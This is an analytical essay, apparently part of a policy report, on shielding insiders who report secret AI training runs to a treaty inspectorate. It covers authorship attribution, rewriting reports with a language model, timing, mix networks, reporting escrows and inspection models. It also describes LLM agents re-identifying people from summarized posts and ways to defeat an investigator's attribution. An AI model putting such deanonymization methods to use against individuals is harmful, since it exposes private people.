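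A tip is probably harder to attribute by style than a book, blog or film review. A report that contains an address, a number and a date may be only 50 words long, which leaves little room for style. Its author is likely to write more formally than she does to colleagues, and she may be trying to disguise her style. But an investigator can still narrow the search when the best match is wrong. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) also measures the average rank a method gives the true author, because accuracy falls as candidates are added. If the method regularly ranks her among the top three of eight, the head of security can concentrate on those three and combine the result with what he already suspects.

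Identifying the writer may not require software. The executive in the Pipeline case recognized his former subordinate's handwriting, and people who have worked together for years often recognize each other's favorite phrases.

### Rewriting a report with a language model

The obvious defense is for the source to have a language model rewrite the report in plain, neutral sentences. The model replaces her punctuation, her favorite words and any errors typical of her native language. It would also change "the winter job", the phrase that pointed to one engineer in the earlier example, to "the training run" if it recognized the phrase as a nickname. She should check for such phrases herself, because a model may mistake a nickname for an official name and keep it.

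If she rewrites the report with her employer's chatbot, the investigator may get a copy with her name on it, and a public chatbot may keep a record that a state could demand. A small model that runs offline on a private device avoids both problems and should be good enough to rewrite a paragraph. She then has to check the new text against the original, since a wrong street number would send inspectors to the wrong building.

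Rewriting changes the style but is meant to keep the facts, and the facts can be enough to identify someone. Work by Lermen and colleagues amounts to a severe test of this. They collected 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, so their real names were known. A language model summarized each user's posts as a profile of stated and inferred facts, and the researchers had names, account handles and other direct identifiers removed. A second model, an agent with web search, then tried to identify each person.

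The agent worked from the summary, not the user's own sentences, so it had little of their original style to go on. It identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. Years of posts also contain many more facts than a short tip. But the head of security has far fewer candidates to check than the agent, which had to search the whole web rather than a list of eight people.

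Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on transcripts of interviews in which scientists described how they use AI. Anthropic had removed some details to protect the participants before publishing the transcripts. Among 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct, but that count is less certain because they had no list of the participants' names to check against. A description of a research project was often enough to identify the scientist, because only a few people in the world had done that work.

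Another experiment compared ways of linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles while keeping 99% of the matches correct. Searching for the most similar profile found 4.4% of the true matches. When a model also reasoned about the best candidates, the figure rose to 45.1%. Much of the gain therefore came from weighing facts against each other. A head of security does the same when he asks who would have known both the size of the project's model and the hour of the crash.

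Even the choice of facts can point to a person. A network engineer is more likely than an accountant to mention faulty switches, and rewording the report doesn't remove that detail. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which sophisticated methods for removing personal details from text still left enough meaning to identify people.

The standard form suggested earlier would also help here, because it leaves little style to rewrite and no room for the switches. But it would not hide when the report arrived, and an investigator who knows the date can still compare it with what each of the eight suspects did that week.

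## Waiting before reporting

The date inspectors arrive is a clue to who reported. If a manager tells four people about a hidden project on Monday and inspectors arrive on Thursday, the head of security will investigate those four first. A source can weaken this clue by waiting. In the meantime, more people may learn the secret, and some insiders, perhaps including the source, may leave the company, which then has fewer ways to punish them. But the training run continues while the source waits, and once it ends there may be little left for inspectors to stop.

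### What a source can gain

Suppose a project has twelve insiders. Four learned something alarming at Monday's briefing, and the other eight have known it for months. The head of security at first suspects all twelve equally. He thinks that over three days, someone who has just learned the news has a 30% chance of reporting it, and someone who has known for months has a 5% chance. If a report arrives within three days of the briefing, each person who attended is six times as likely to be the source as each person who didn't, and the probability for each of the four rises from 8% to 19%. If the source attended but waits six weeks, the head of security has little reason to connect her report with the briefing. She should still consider what has happened just before she reports, because a report that follows someone else's briefing may point to an innocent colleague.

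The FBI's cases against Stephen Kim and Perez-Lugones relied partly on the short time between each man's access to a report and the news story that followed. A gap of several months would have weakened this evidence, but the FBI would still have known who had opened each report.

Waiting can also help because the anonymity set for a fact grows as new people join the team and learn it. People who leave the company stay in the set because they still know the fact. Even a six-person team that replaces one member a month will have had nine members after three months.

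Leaving the company protects a source from dismissal, but it may still sue her or warn other employers about her, and a state can still arrest her. A recent resignation also attracts suspicion. A former employee usually stops learning about the project on her last day, so a detailed report that mentions nothing after 20 March may suggest its author left around then.

### What a mix network delays

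*Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) introduced the idea of protecting senders by delaying and batching their messages. It addresses the "traffic analysis problem" of keeping secret who writes to whom, and when. The sender encrypts a message for its recipient, adds the recipient's address, and encrypts the result again for a relay called a mix. The mix removes the outer layer of encryption, discards duplicates, and collects items of equal size into a batch, which it sends out in alphabetical order. Someone who watches every line may see 100 items go in and 100 come out, but cannot match the incoming items to the outgoing ones. A series of mixes protects the sender as long as at least one of them is honest.

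Delaying a report in the mix does not change what the inspectorate reads, because the mix removes only the outer layer of encryption and the text is under the inner one. Even if the mix held the warehouse engineer's report for a year, the details in it would still match only three people.

Mavroudis and Elahi explain that a network relay holds messages back so that several people's messages are inside it at once. Delay alone does not hide a sender. In their simulations, the observer ignores periods when nobody sends anything. They also found that methods with similar average delays can differ in how well they protect users. By analogy, a source who waits gains cover from the people who learn the secret in the meantime, and a month in which nobody new learns it adds nothing to her anonymity set.

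A mix also doesn't hide who has sent messages to it. To fix this, Chaum proposed that every participant supply the same number of messages to each batch, some of them dummies. An inspectorate could ask staff at declared laboratories to do this, perhaps through an app that sends a message every night. But in a hidden project of eight people, the source may be the only one who has the app.

### Where waiting gives no cover

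Waiting before reporting won't reliably protect a source if her employer keeps permanent access logs. If the company logged six people opening the file with the model's size by March, the same six names will still be on the list in June. Some other evidence does disappear with time, since many cameras overwrite old footage and colleagues forget who was in the room.

Dated facts also point to the people who were there at the time, however late the report arrives. A report that gives the hour of a crash in March fits the March night shift. Waiting for newcomers to join helps the source only if she leaves out anything they would not know. She could write as if she had joined the project last week, giving the address and describing the chips and their current use. Even "the chips have been here since spring" could rule out some newcomers.

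In a tightly closed project, waiting may gain the source almost nothing. A violator who keeps to the small, vetted group that Baker and colleagues describe may never add anyone. If the same six people know about the project throughout, the anonymity set does not grow. Waiting would then only make the report harder to link to a particular meeting or shift, and perhaps give the source time to get out of her employer's reach.

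### From 6 insiders to 40

An invented case illustrates what a source might gain and lose by waiting. Six people know about a run on 1,000 H100s when it starts, and that number rises steadily to 40 by the time the run ends 90 days later. The inspectorate needs 14 days to stop the run after receiving a report. By the treaty drafters' arithmetic, the run passes the legal limit after just under 12 days.

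| Day of report | People who know | Chance that one guess is right | Day the run stops | Training completed, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 17% | 14 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 12 | 8% | 29 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 17 | 6% | 44 | 3.8 |
| 45 | 23 | 4% | 59 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 29 | 3% | 74 | 6.3 |
| 90 | 40 | 2.5% | 90 (finished) | 7.7 |

About three-quarters of the drop in the chance of correctly guessing the source comes in the first month of waiting, and the rest comes over the next two. Training continues at the same pace throughout, so a source who wanted both some anonymity and a useful result might report around day 30. Inspectors would then stop the run when it had used slightly less computing than DeepSeek-R1 took. If she waited until day 90, they would find a finished model.

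Waiting can also help someone who already attracts suspicion. If the investigator thinks she is five times as likely to be the source as each of her colleagues, the probability that she is the source is 50% in the group of six and 11% in the group of 40. This assumes he thinks each newcomer is as likely to report as each of her original colleagues. If he thinks newcomers are only half as likely, the 11% rises to 19%.

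The example uses assumptions that favor waiting. Its figure of forty people is higher than the earlier estimate that 5 to 30 people could say a violation was under way at a cluster this size. The team may also grow late. If most of the newcomers are testers who arrive in the last two weeks, a source who waits 60 days still has only five colleagues to hide among. She probably cannot see the hiring plan, so she may delay her report by two months and gain no cover.

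### How long training runs last

The most advanced runs now often last longer than 90 days. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) says a frontier run can take from days to months. In a comment on the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a researcher at the research group Epoch AI wrote that large runs, such as the one for the 2024 model Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. Epoch AI also estimates from 38 leading language models that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate, 90 days would become about six months after two years. That matches an outside commentator's estimate in *GPT 6*, which puts the main training stage of OpenAI's GPT-6 at about January to July 2026.

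Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months waste money, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the developer wants a model by a fixed date, and the value of each day of training depends on when the run started. If that value grows at a rate g per year for later starts, a run of T years achieves an amount proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that methods become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range for this limit is 6 to 14 months, and it expects leading developers to reach the limit in about 2027.

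A hidden run might not follow this pattern. If an agreement slowed research into better methods, a violator would lose less by starting early and training for longer. If only chips improved, at the same rate as before, the best length by this formula would be more than three years. A violator would also need more time because he would have few chips. But each extra month gives somebody another chance to report him, so he may accept a weaker model to finish sooner.

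The source may also have something to report before the final training run begins, because undeclared chips already break the draft treaty. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe the final run as the last step, after companies have run experiments, generated training data, and trained models that they never release. If the company spends its first two months on installation and experiments, a source who knows about the chips early can wait a month and still report before the final run starts.

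### How long whistleblowers have waited

Many insiders report within months of discovering wrongdoing, but a training run may be over by then. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined cases from 1978 to 2020 picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 67% of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and the average wait was less than a year in the 25 cases with enough data.

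A wait of a year is about four times as long as a 90-day run. The averages are consistent with a typical wait of either two weeks or ten months, so they do not show how many of these people would have reported in time. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, so an outside authority may have heard even later.

Most of these whistleblowers had more time. In 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date is known, it lasted a median of three years. Investigators can often still stop a fraud six months after an employee notices it, but by then a hidden training run may have produced its model.

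At least 77% of these whistleblowers reported while they still had their jobs, which suggests that few waited in order to leave first. Only four sought anonymity, so most were not waiting for a better way to hide their identity. Beri and Baker warn that their sample is small and leans toward famous, successful cases. It also leaves out insiders who kept putting off reporting and never did it, so it probably makes insiders look readier to report than they are.

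### Setting a deadline for detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a method for deciding how quickly it must detect a diversion. Under the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The conversion time assumes that the state has already built the other parts and tested its methods.

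| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Material that needs further processing first, such as low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The match is loose, since a state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. The IAEA also allowed longer deadlines in states where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear activity. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA keeps the same conversion times but treats detection time as an estimate for planning inspections. It also describes targets for individual states, such as a required chance of detecting a diversion within a set period.

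For AI, the closest equivalent to conversion time is how long a cluster needs to reach the banned level of training. The figures below extend the treaty drafters' arithmetic to clusters of other sizes, assuming the chips work equally efficiently in each.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | About 4 months |
| 1,000 | Just under 12 days |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours |
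| 100,000 | About 3 hours |

A source at one of the largest clusters probably has the most people to hide among, but she has almost no time to wait for more to join. At the smallest clusters, she can wait months, but the team may never grow. For anything above about 1,000 chips, the deadline should start when the undeclared chips arrive. If it started with the training run, the inspectorate could not organize an inspection before the run passed the limit.

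A model does not become dangerous as soon as it passes the limit, so an inspectorate might still do a lot of good by stopping a run at two or three times the legal level. The end of the run is the more important deadline, because people can copy a finished model without being detected, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Under Shavit's plan, chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train, which inspectors could check later. In the worked example, inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a large run within 30 days of its end. That might deter a violator, but the model could be copied before inspectors caught the run. To catch a run before it finished, Shavit would have inspectors check chips continually and look for a fraction of the banned amount of training.

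Monitoring equipment at a known site might meet a short deadline without a human source. In one test, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* used electrical power measurements to flag 87% of disguised runs after a day. A hidden warehouse has no such monitor, so the inspectorate may have to rely on a person who has good reasons to wait before reporting.

### Who waits and who bears the cost

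If the source decides when to report, she can use what only she knows, such as which meetings she attended and whether the team is growing, but she may not know how close the run is to finishing. If she waits too long, the rest of the world suffers most of the harm, because inspectors cannot act before they receive a report. Waiting is also risky for her, since she may lose access or the company may move the chips and make the address useless. Each of 40 insiders may also assume that one of the others has already reported.

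The source can instead report at once and let the inspectorate delay its visit. The inspectorate can check power use and customs records in the meantime, and visit sooner if the run seems close to finishing. Other states still bear the risk that the run continues, but someone whose job is to judge that risk now knows about it. This seems better than a long wait by the source, if the inspectorate can keep the report secret. But the accused government might read the report weeks before the visit under the draft treaty's rule on sharing information with the United States and China.

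The source faces a different problem here. She cannot tell whether anyone is acting on her report, and if she loses patience and writes again, the second report may contain new clues to her identity. Chaum's 1981 design lets her include an untraceable return address, encrypted in layers that only the mixes can open, one at a time. The inspectorate can then reply through the mixes without learning who she is. Each address works only once, so she would have to supply one for each reply she expected. A reply such as "received, please do not write again" would be enough to reassure her, though she would need to collect it on a device her employer does not monitor.

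A third party could also hold every report until the first of the next month. An investigator who learns the release date would then know only that the report arrived on some day of the previous month. If the third party instead released each report exactly 30 days after receiving it, the investigator could count back to the day it arrived. With monthly releases, the average wait is about 15 days. Because every report follows the same schedule, the delay reveals nothing about the source's own plans.

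Releasing reports only once a month delays urgent ones, which harms everyone an earlier inspection would have protected. A run on 1,000 H100s would pass the legal limit in less than the average wait. The service could offer immediate release for urgent reports, but an insider who chose it would no longer have the monthly date to hide when she wrote. And if reports about hidden projects are rare, a monthly batch may contain only one. The batch would still hide the day she wrote, but it would not mix her report with others.

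## Pooling reports from several people

A service could hold each report until somebody else has reported the same project, instead of releasing it on a fixed date. This arrangement, called a reporting escrow, is meant for people who would report wrongdoing if they knew they would not be the only accuser. In a team of five, though, there may never be a second report, and if there is, each member is more likely to have written one.

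### How an escrow works

In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed the idea mainly for reporting sexual harassment at universities. They compare victims to hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe, none of which wants to dive first because there may be a killer whale in the water. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish than a group, and she can't know whether others will support her. An escrow lets her deposit a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only once a set number of people have accused the same person.

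Callisto, an American nonprofit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe a version that works in four steps:

1. The user writes an account of what happened and identifies the accused by an email address, phone number or social media page. Her computer encrypts all this before sending it.
2. The system looks for a match. A server helps her computer turn the identifier into a random-looking value without learning the identifier itself. The same identifier always gives the same value, so two reports about one person carry the same label.
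3. The threshold is two. From the random-looking value, the user's computer derives a line, Y = aX + k, and deposits one point on it. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one report reveals nothing about the line. A second user who names the same person deposits another point on the same line. The two points together give k, which unlocks both reports.
4. The system releases the reports to lawyers, who contact each user separately and explain her options.

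A user who reports the same person twice deposits the same point both times, so she can't trigger a release alone. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), the version that Callisto launched nationally in October 2023 also asks both users for consent at every stage after a match.

There is some evidence that this encourages reporting. In Callisto's survey of more than 200 survivors, most thought reporting was worth it only if they knew there were other victims. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites figures from universities that used an earlier version of Callisto. Survivors who visited the site were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. But people who visit such a site may already be thinking about reporting, so the site probably did not cause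 the whole difference.

An escrow for AI projects would need a different way to match reports. Two victims of the same man can both name him, but in a compartmented project one insider may know only the warehouse's address and another only the model's code name, so their reports would never match. Callisto lets users enter several identifiers and matches reports that share any one of them, so an inspectorate could ask for the employer, the site and the project's name. Matching on the employer alone would link more reports about the same project, but in a large company it could also link reports about unrelated matters.

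### A threshold in a team of five

If five people know about a hidden project and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will report, but only a 26% chance that at least two will and a 6% chance that at least three will. The table gives the same calculation for larger teams.

| People who know | At least 1 reports | At least 2 report | At least 3 report |
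|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 8 | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| 12 | 93% | 73% | 44% |
| 40 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

With a threshold of two, the inspectorate would therefore lose almost none of its cases in teams of 40 but more than half in teams of five.

This comparison doesn't account for the purpose of escrows, which is to make people more willing to report. But the increase would have to be large. For a threshold of two to produce a report in 67% of cases, each of the five people would need about a 40% probability of being willing to deposit one, twice the original figure. A threshold of three would require about 60%.

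The five people's decisions are also unlikely to be independent, since a project that alarms one engineer will probably alarm others. Suppose that in half of all projects each person would report with a probability of 40%, and in the other half nobody would. The average is still 20%, but the chance of at least two reports rises from 26% to 33%, while the chance of at least one falls from 67% to 46%. When colleagues share the same worries, a two-report threshold therefore misses fewer of the projects that someone reports, though it still misses some.

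Ayres and Unkovic found a similar problem in a simulation of professors who each harass one to four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow, and that 15% of those who would have stayed silent would use one. With a threshold of two, the escrow raised the share of harassing professors who were investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. But 74% of the deposited complaints never found a match, rising to 97.1% with a threshold of three. Professors with a single victim became slightly less likely to be investigated, because a few victims who would have complained directly used the escrow instead. When the researchers assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow reduced investigations overall. They based their assumptions on informal guesses by professors and students, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

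An escrow for hidden projects could likewise do harm if the one engineer who would have reported alone used it instead. It might hold her report until the training run was over because nobody else had filed one. Research on workplace harassment has found that victims are often alone in their teams, and even a threshold of two shuts those victims out. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors file a direct complaint at any time. An inspectorate could go further and ask each depositor to choose a date on which the escrow will either release the report without a match or delete it.

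Arun and colleagues let each depositor choose her own threshold. Their system releases a group of matching reports only if the group is large enough for everyone in it. If three people choose thresholds of two, three and five, the system releases nothing. If a fourth person then deposits a matching report with a threshold of three, the system releases every report except the one with a threshold of five. Arun and colleagues think that one or two supporters may be little better than none for someone who accuses an employer or a government. They think 50 or even 5,000 might be more suitable, but nobody in the warehouse could set a threshold above eight.

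### More authors, less anonymity

If an investigator equally suspects five people of writing a report, each has a one-in-five chance of being an author if one of them wrote it, and a three-in-five chance if three wrote it together. An employer who dismisses one of the five at random would punish an author 20% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

Pooling can increase entropy, the investigator's uncertainty about the full list of authors, while exposing each author more. Three authors can be chosen from five people in ten ways, so he needs 3.3 bits of information to identify the whole group, compared with 2.3 bits to identify a lone author. But three of the five people are now authors, so he is more likely to be right about anyone he accuses. If all five contributed, he would have nothing left to find out. Ayres and Unkovic noticed this danger in anonymous surveys, where a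 unanimous answer reveals what everybody said. They suggested that an escrow pass on only a random selection of the answers.

If an escrow publishes a threshold of two, the investigator knows that any report it releases has at least two authors. An inspectorate could avoid this by accepting single and pooled reports through the same channel and never disclosing how many people contributed. The investigator might then look for only one author and stop when he thought he had found her.

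Pooling instead offers safety in numbers, which protects people after the employer has identified them. Three colleagues are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than one, and a company that fires three of its five engineers may have to stop the project. This would do little to protect them from a state willing to detain all five.

#### Where pooling does help to hide a source

Pooling can improve anonymity when the authors know different things. In the earlier example of a twelve-person team, six people knew the model's size and three knew the hour of the crash, but only one knew both, so a report containing both facts identified her. If the investigator knows that two people wrote the report and contributed one fact each, 17 pairs of authors are possible, and she is in seven of them. The probability that she is one of the authors falls from 100% to 41%.

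Pooling can also reduce the amount of detail each report needs. People who deposit reports in an escrow can't copy an earlier accusation because they don't know what others have written. Ayres and Unkovic argue that agreement between such reports is strong evidence. If two insiders separately name the same warehouse, the inspectorate may believe them without hearing about faulty switches. The argument fails if the two have colluded, as two employees of a rival company might.

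#### False deposits

An investigator can deposit a report himself to find out whether anyone else has. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own social media accounts into Callisto's system, so the lawyers begin by checking whether each report is genuine. Arun and colleagues consider all escrows vulnerable to such probes. They propose tying every deposit to a real identity and revealing that identity to the authorities once there is a match. *Cryptography for #MeToo* also proposes a design that makes false accusations traceable. Both approaches discourage people who fear the law, so they may not deter a head of security acting for his own government.

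In the warehouse case, if the head of security wanted to probe the escrow for the engineer's report, he would have to describe his own hidden project to get a match, and the match would send her report to the inspectorate. But if the escrow asked for consent after a match, as Callisto does, he would learn that somebody had reported and could refuse to continue, leaving her as the only source again. An escrow for hidden projects should therefore release matching reports automatically, even though this gives sources less control.

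The operator of the escrow is another risk. Arun and colleagues divide each report among several independent organizations, so that an attacker who controls fewer than half of them learns nothing. For an AI agreement, these organizations could be in different countries. Rajan and colleagues reply that people find it hard to trust a collective in which nobody is clearly accountable. They also object to registering users in advance, because whoever keeps the register knows who is likely to report. Arun and colleagues want early registration because someone who registers just after an incident attracts attention. A company could register all its staff on their first day, but one that was hiding a project would be unlikely to offer this.

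### When accusers depend on one another

Requiring several accusers can also make each accusation less believable. Pei and Strulovici show this in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), which models a boss, the witnesses to his possible offenses, and a judge whose only evidence is their testimony. An accuser suffers retaliation if the judge acquits the boss. Witnesses also have private loyalties and grudges, so some may accuse an innocent boss.

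With a single witness, the model works well. Let q be the probability that an accusation leads to conviction, c the cost of retaliation, and b the witness's additional wish to see a guilty man punished. Let ω measure how much the witness would privately prefer an acquittal, with negative values for a grudge. The witness accuses the boss if

ω ≤ b − c(1 − q)/q after seeing an offense, or

ω ≤ −c(1 − q)/q after seeing none.

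Fear of retaliation lowers both limits by the same amount. If ω follows a standard normal distribution, with b at 1 and the retaliation term at 2, a witness who saw an offense is 7 times as likely to accuse the boss as one who did not. If the retaliation term rises to 4, that witness is 43 times as likely to do so. Accusations therefore become very rare but more convincing as the fear of retaliation grows.

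This fails when there are two witnesses, each of whom can see a different offense. Suppose the punishment is severe, and the judge convicts if it is likely enough that the boss committed at least one offense. Pei and Strulovici prove that the judge will then convict only if both witnesses accuse the boss. The boss responds by committing at most one offense. A witness who sees an offense concludes that the other saw nothing and probably won't support her, so she hesitates to accuse him. A witness who sees nothing thinks the other may have seen an offense, so she becomes more willing to accuse him. True and false accusations become harder to tell apart, and offenses become common. Adding more witnesses makes the problem worse.

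An escrow that hides accusations until both witnesses have made one removes the risk of retaliation. But it also lets people with grudges accuse the boss without risk, so in this model it replaces missed offenses with false convictions.

Unlike the witnesses in the model, the eight people in the warehouse all know about the same training run, so an engineer who knows of the violation also knows that seven others could confirm it. Pei and Strulovici find that when witnesses' observations tend to agree, the risk of retaliation makes their reports more informative. The model's result is therefore a weaker argument against an escrow for hidden projects than against one for harassment. But a violator who knew that the inspectorate acted only on matching reports could divide the work until hardly any two people could testify to the same violation, much as the boss in the model limits himself to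 one offense.

The two economists propose several remedies, all of which have costs:

- The judge can consider each accusation separately. But a man who is 80% likely to be guilty of each of two independent offenses then escapes a 90% standard of proof, even though there is a 96% chance that he committed at least one.
- A milder punishment can make a single accusation enough for a conviction. Fewer people then offend, but those who do commit more offenses.
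- In an earlier version, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), they consider paying a witness who accuses the boss alone. This costs money and invites collusion. If fines on silent witnesses fund the payments, people have a new reason to join an accusation regardless of what they saw.
- The same version suggests giving each boss fewer subordinates, so that there are fewer potential witnesses whose reports depend on one another.

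An inspectorate can adopt the first two more easily than a court can, because it doesn't have to convict anyone on the strength of a report. It can visit the warehouse and see whether the chips are there. An inspection is milder than a prison sentence, and it replaces testimony with physical evidence. The inspectorate therefore has good reason to act on one credible report and to offer an escrow only to people who refuse to report alone. Pei and Strulovici quote Keith Hiatt of the University of California, Berkeley, who feared that Callisto might reinforce the attitude that women need corroboration to be believed. If escrows became the normal route, members of the inspectorate's council might similarly dismiss any report from only one person.

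### Journalists as informal escrows

Reporters often pool sources without any special software. One insider describes a problem, the reporter looks for others who can confirm it, and the published story attributes the information to, say, "four people familiar with the matter". The reporter usually knows who the sources are and can decide case by case how many are enough. A reporter can also seek out a second source, whereas an escrow has to wait for one. But in a team of eight, the reporter's calls might reach someone who tells the head of security.

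The 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety that AIWI selected show how pooling reports works at AI companies. AIWI often gives the number of insiders behind a story, but not how many people had access to the information, so the last column below is inferred from what each story was about.

| Subject of the story | Insiders who spoke | People who probably knew |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for child abuse images at xAI | More than 30 | A large workforce that labeled data |
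| Use of xAI's Grok to monitor US federal staff | Nearly 20 | Officials and managers in several parts of government |
| Shorter safety testing at OpenAI | 8 | Testers inside and outside the company |
| OpenAI's reluctance to publish research on job losses | 4 | Researchers and readers of an internal memo |
| Delays in the Stargate data center program | 3 | Staff at OpenAI and its partners |
| Meta's rules on chatbots and children | 1 | Legal, engineering and other staff who handled a 200-page document |

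The closest case to the warehouse is xAI, whose safety organization had only two or three people for most of 2025. In February 2026 the Washington Post reported that safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the company's tools could be used to make sexual images of children. If the story had relied only on that organization's current members, the company would have had very few suspects. But the reporters spoke to more than half a dozen people who had already left xAI or its sister company X, so the pool of possible sources was larger.

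The Meta case shows that corroboration doesn't have to come from a second person. One employee was enough because Reuters had the document and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. Chips that inspectors can see for themselves could also corroborate a report from an insider at a hidden project, without the insider having to risk copying a file.

AIWI counted more anonymous disclosures in the year to February 2026 than named whistleblowers in almost a decade. This suggests that many insiders are willing to talk, but it is poor evidence that they stay unidentified. A source the company identified and quietly dismissed might be listed as anonymous, and one who became publicly known might not be listed at all. The list also omits stories that reporters dropped because they could not find a second source, which probably happens more often when few people know the facts.

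Newspapers also publish how many sources a story has, which an inspectorate should keep secret. If a story cites "three people directly involved" and only eight people were involved, each of the eight has a 38% chance of being a source.

### Asking several people to sign

Scher lists employee statements as one way to verify research restrictions. Organizations likely to do banned research would periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each asserting that no such research is under way or planned. The method is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports and makes false certification a crime. Scher considers the method cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

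Here an insider sends a warning by refusing to sign, and the employer sees the refusal no later than the inspectorate does. There is no anonymity set, because the investigator knows whose signature is missing. If an engineer has signed every quarter for two years and then stops, the investigator also knows roughly when she learned something. She could claim that she no longer knew enough about the company's work to vouch for it, but he might not believe her.

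The company can also avoid refusals by choosing people who know nothing about the hidden project. If eight of its 1,000 employees know about it, there is a 96% chance that none of five employees picked at random will know, so all five can sign honestly. Letting the inspectorate choose the five would therefore help very little unless the inspectorate already knew which teams to suspect.

Signatures might deter some violations, since a manager who would keep quiet about a project may be unwilling to risk prison by denying it in writing. But an insider who gives in and signs a false denial commits an offense herself, so she may be less likely to report the project afterward unless the agreement promises immunity to people who correct false statements.

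## Random inspections and routine interviews as cover for a source

Leaving out details, waiting and pooling are ways to hide which member of a team wrote a report. An inspectorate can also try to hide whether anybody wrote one. If inspectors regularly visit sites that nobody has complained about, a head of security cannot be sure that a visit means one of his staff has talked. Likewise, if inspectors interview every engineer in a company twice a year, an interview is no reason to suspect any of them.

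### Why inspecting only after accusations silences the source

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, worked out how an authority should use such unprompted visits. They published the final version in 2019 as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. They had corrupt officials and contractors in mind, so applying their model to an AI agreement is an inference.

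In AI terms, the model has three players: an inspectorate, a company, and one insider who always knows whether the company is breaking the rules. They move in this order:

1. The inspectorate announces two probabilities. It will inspect with probability σ₁ if the insider accuses the company, and with probability σ₀ if she reports that all is well.
2. The company decides whether to violate the agreement. It also tells the insider how severely it will punish her if inspectors come.
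3. The insider sends one of the two messages.
4. The inspectorate inspects or stays away, according to the probabilities it announced. If it inspects, the company carries out its threat.

The company never sees the message, so it can base punishment only on whether inspectors came. The intervention ratio, λ = σ₁/σ₀, measures how strongly an inspection indicates an accusation.

The obvious policy is to inspect after every accusation and never otherwise, but an inspection then proves that the insider accused the company. The company can therefore threaten to ruin her if inspectors ever appear. She keeps quiet, so inspectors never appear, and the company can make the threat as severe as it likes because it never has to carry it out. The policy would work perfectly if the insider always told the truth, because the company would comply and the inspectorate would never have to visit.

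If inspections sometimes follow a report that nothing is wrong, carrying out the company's threat will sometimes mean punishing an insider who did what it wanted. This hurts the company too, for example when it loses an engineer the project needs. If σ₀, the probability of such an inspection, is high enough, the company does better to let the insider report a violation or to comply with the agreement. Any policy that works must therefore include some inspections of companies whose insiders have reported nothing wrong.

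The argument depends on the company keeping its word. A real head of security might threaten everyone and then, after an inspection, punish only the people he had other reasons to suspect. The model partly allows for this, because in its general form the company can also base punishment on information that leaks out after an inspection.

### The best policy in a numerical example

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate their model with a numerical example. The company gains 5 from violating the agreement and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. If it punishes the insider by an amount r, it loses 20r. When inspectors catch a violation, the insider gains 4 if she reported it and 1 if she didn't, minus any punishment. When they inspect an innocent company, the company loses nothing but the insider loses 2, so she has no reason to accuse it falsely.

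An insider who knows of a violation will report it if

σ₁(4 − r) ≥ σ₀(1 − r), or r ≤ (4λ − 1)/(λ − 1).

To silence her, the company must threaten a punishment slightly above this limit. The limit falls as λ rises, because a report then makes punishment much more likely, so a milder threat is enough.

The company next compares two costs. If it lets her report, it expects to lose 10σ₁. If it silences her, inspectors still come with probability σ₀, and it then loses 10 and has to pay 20r for the punishment. Silencing her is cheaper if

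σ₀(10 + 20r) < 10σ₁, or 1 + 2r < λ.

Putting the limit for r into this condition gives λ² − 10λ + 3 = 0 at the point where the costs are equal. The relevant solution is λ ≈ 9.69. The company silences the insider above that ratio, and she reports below it.

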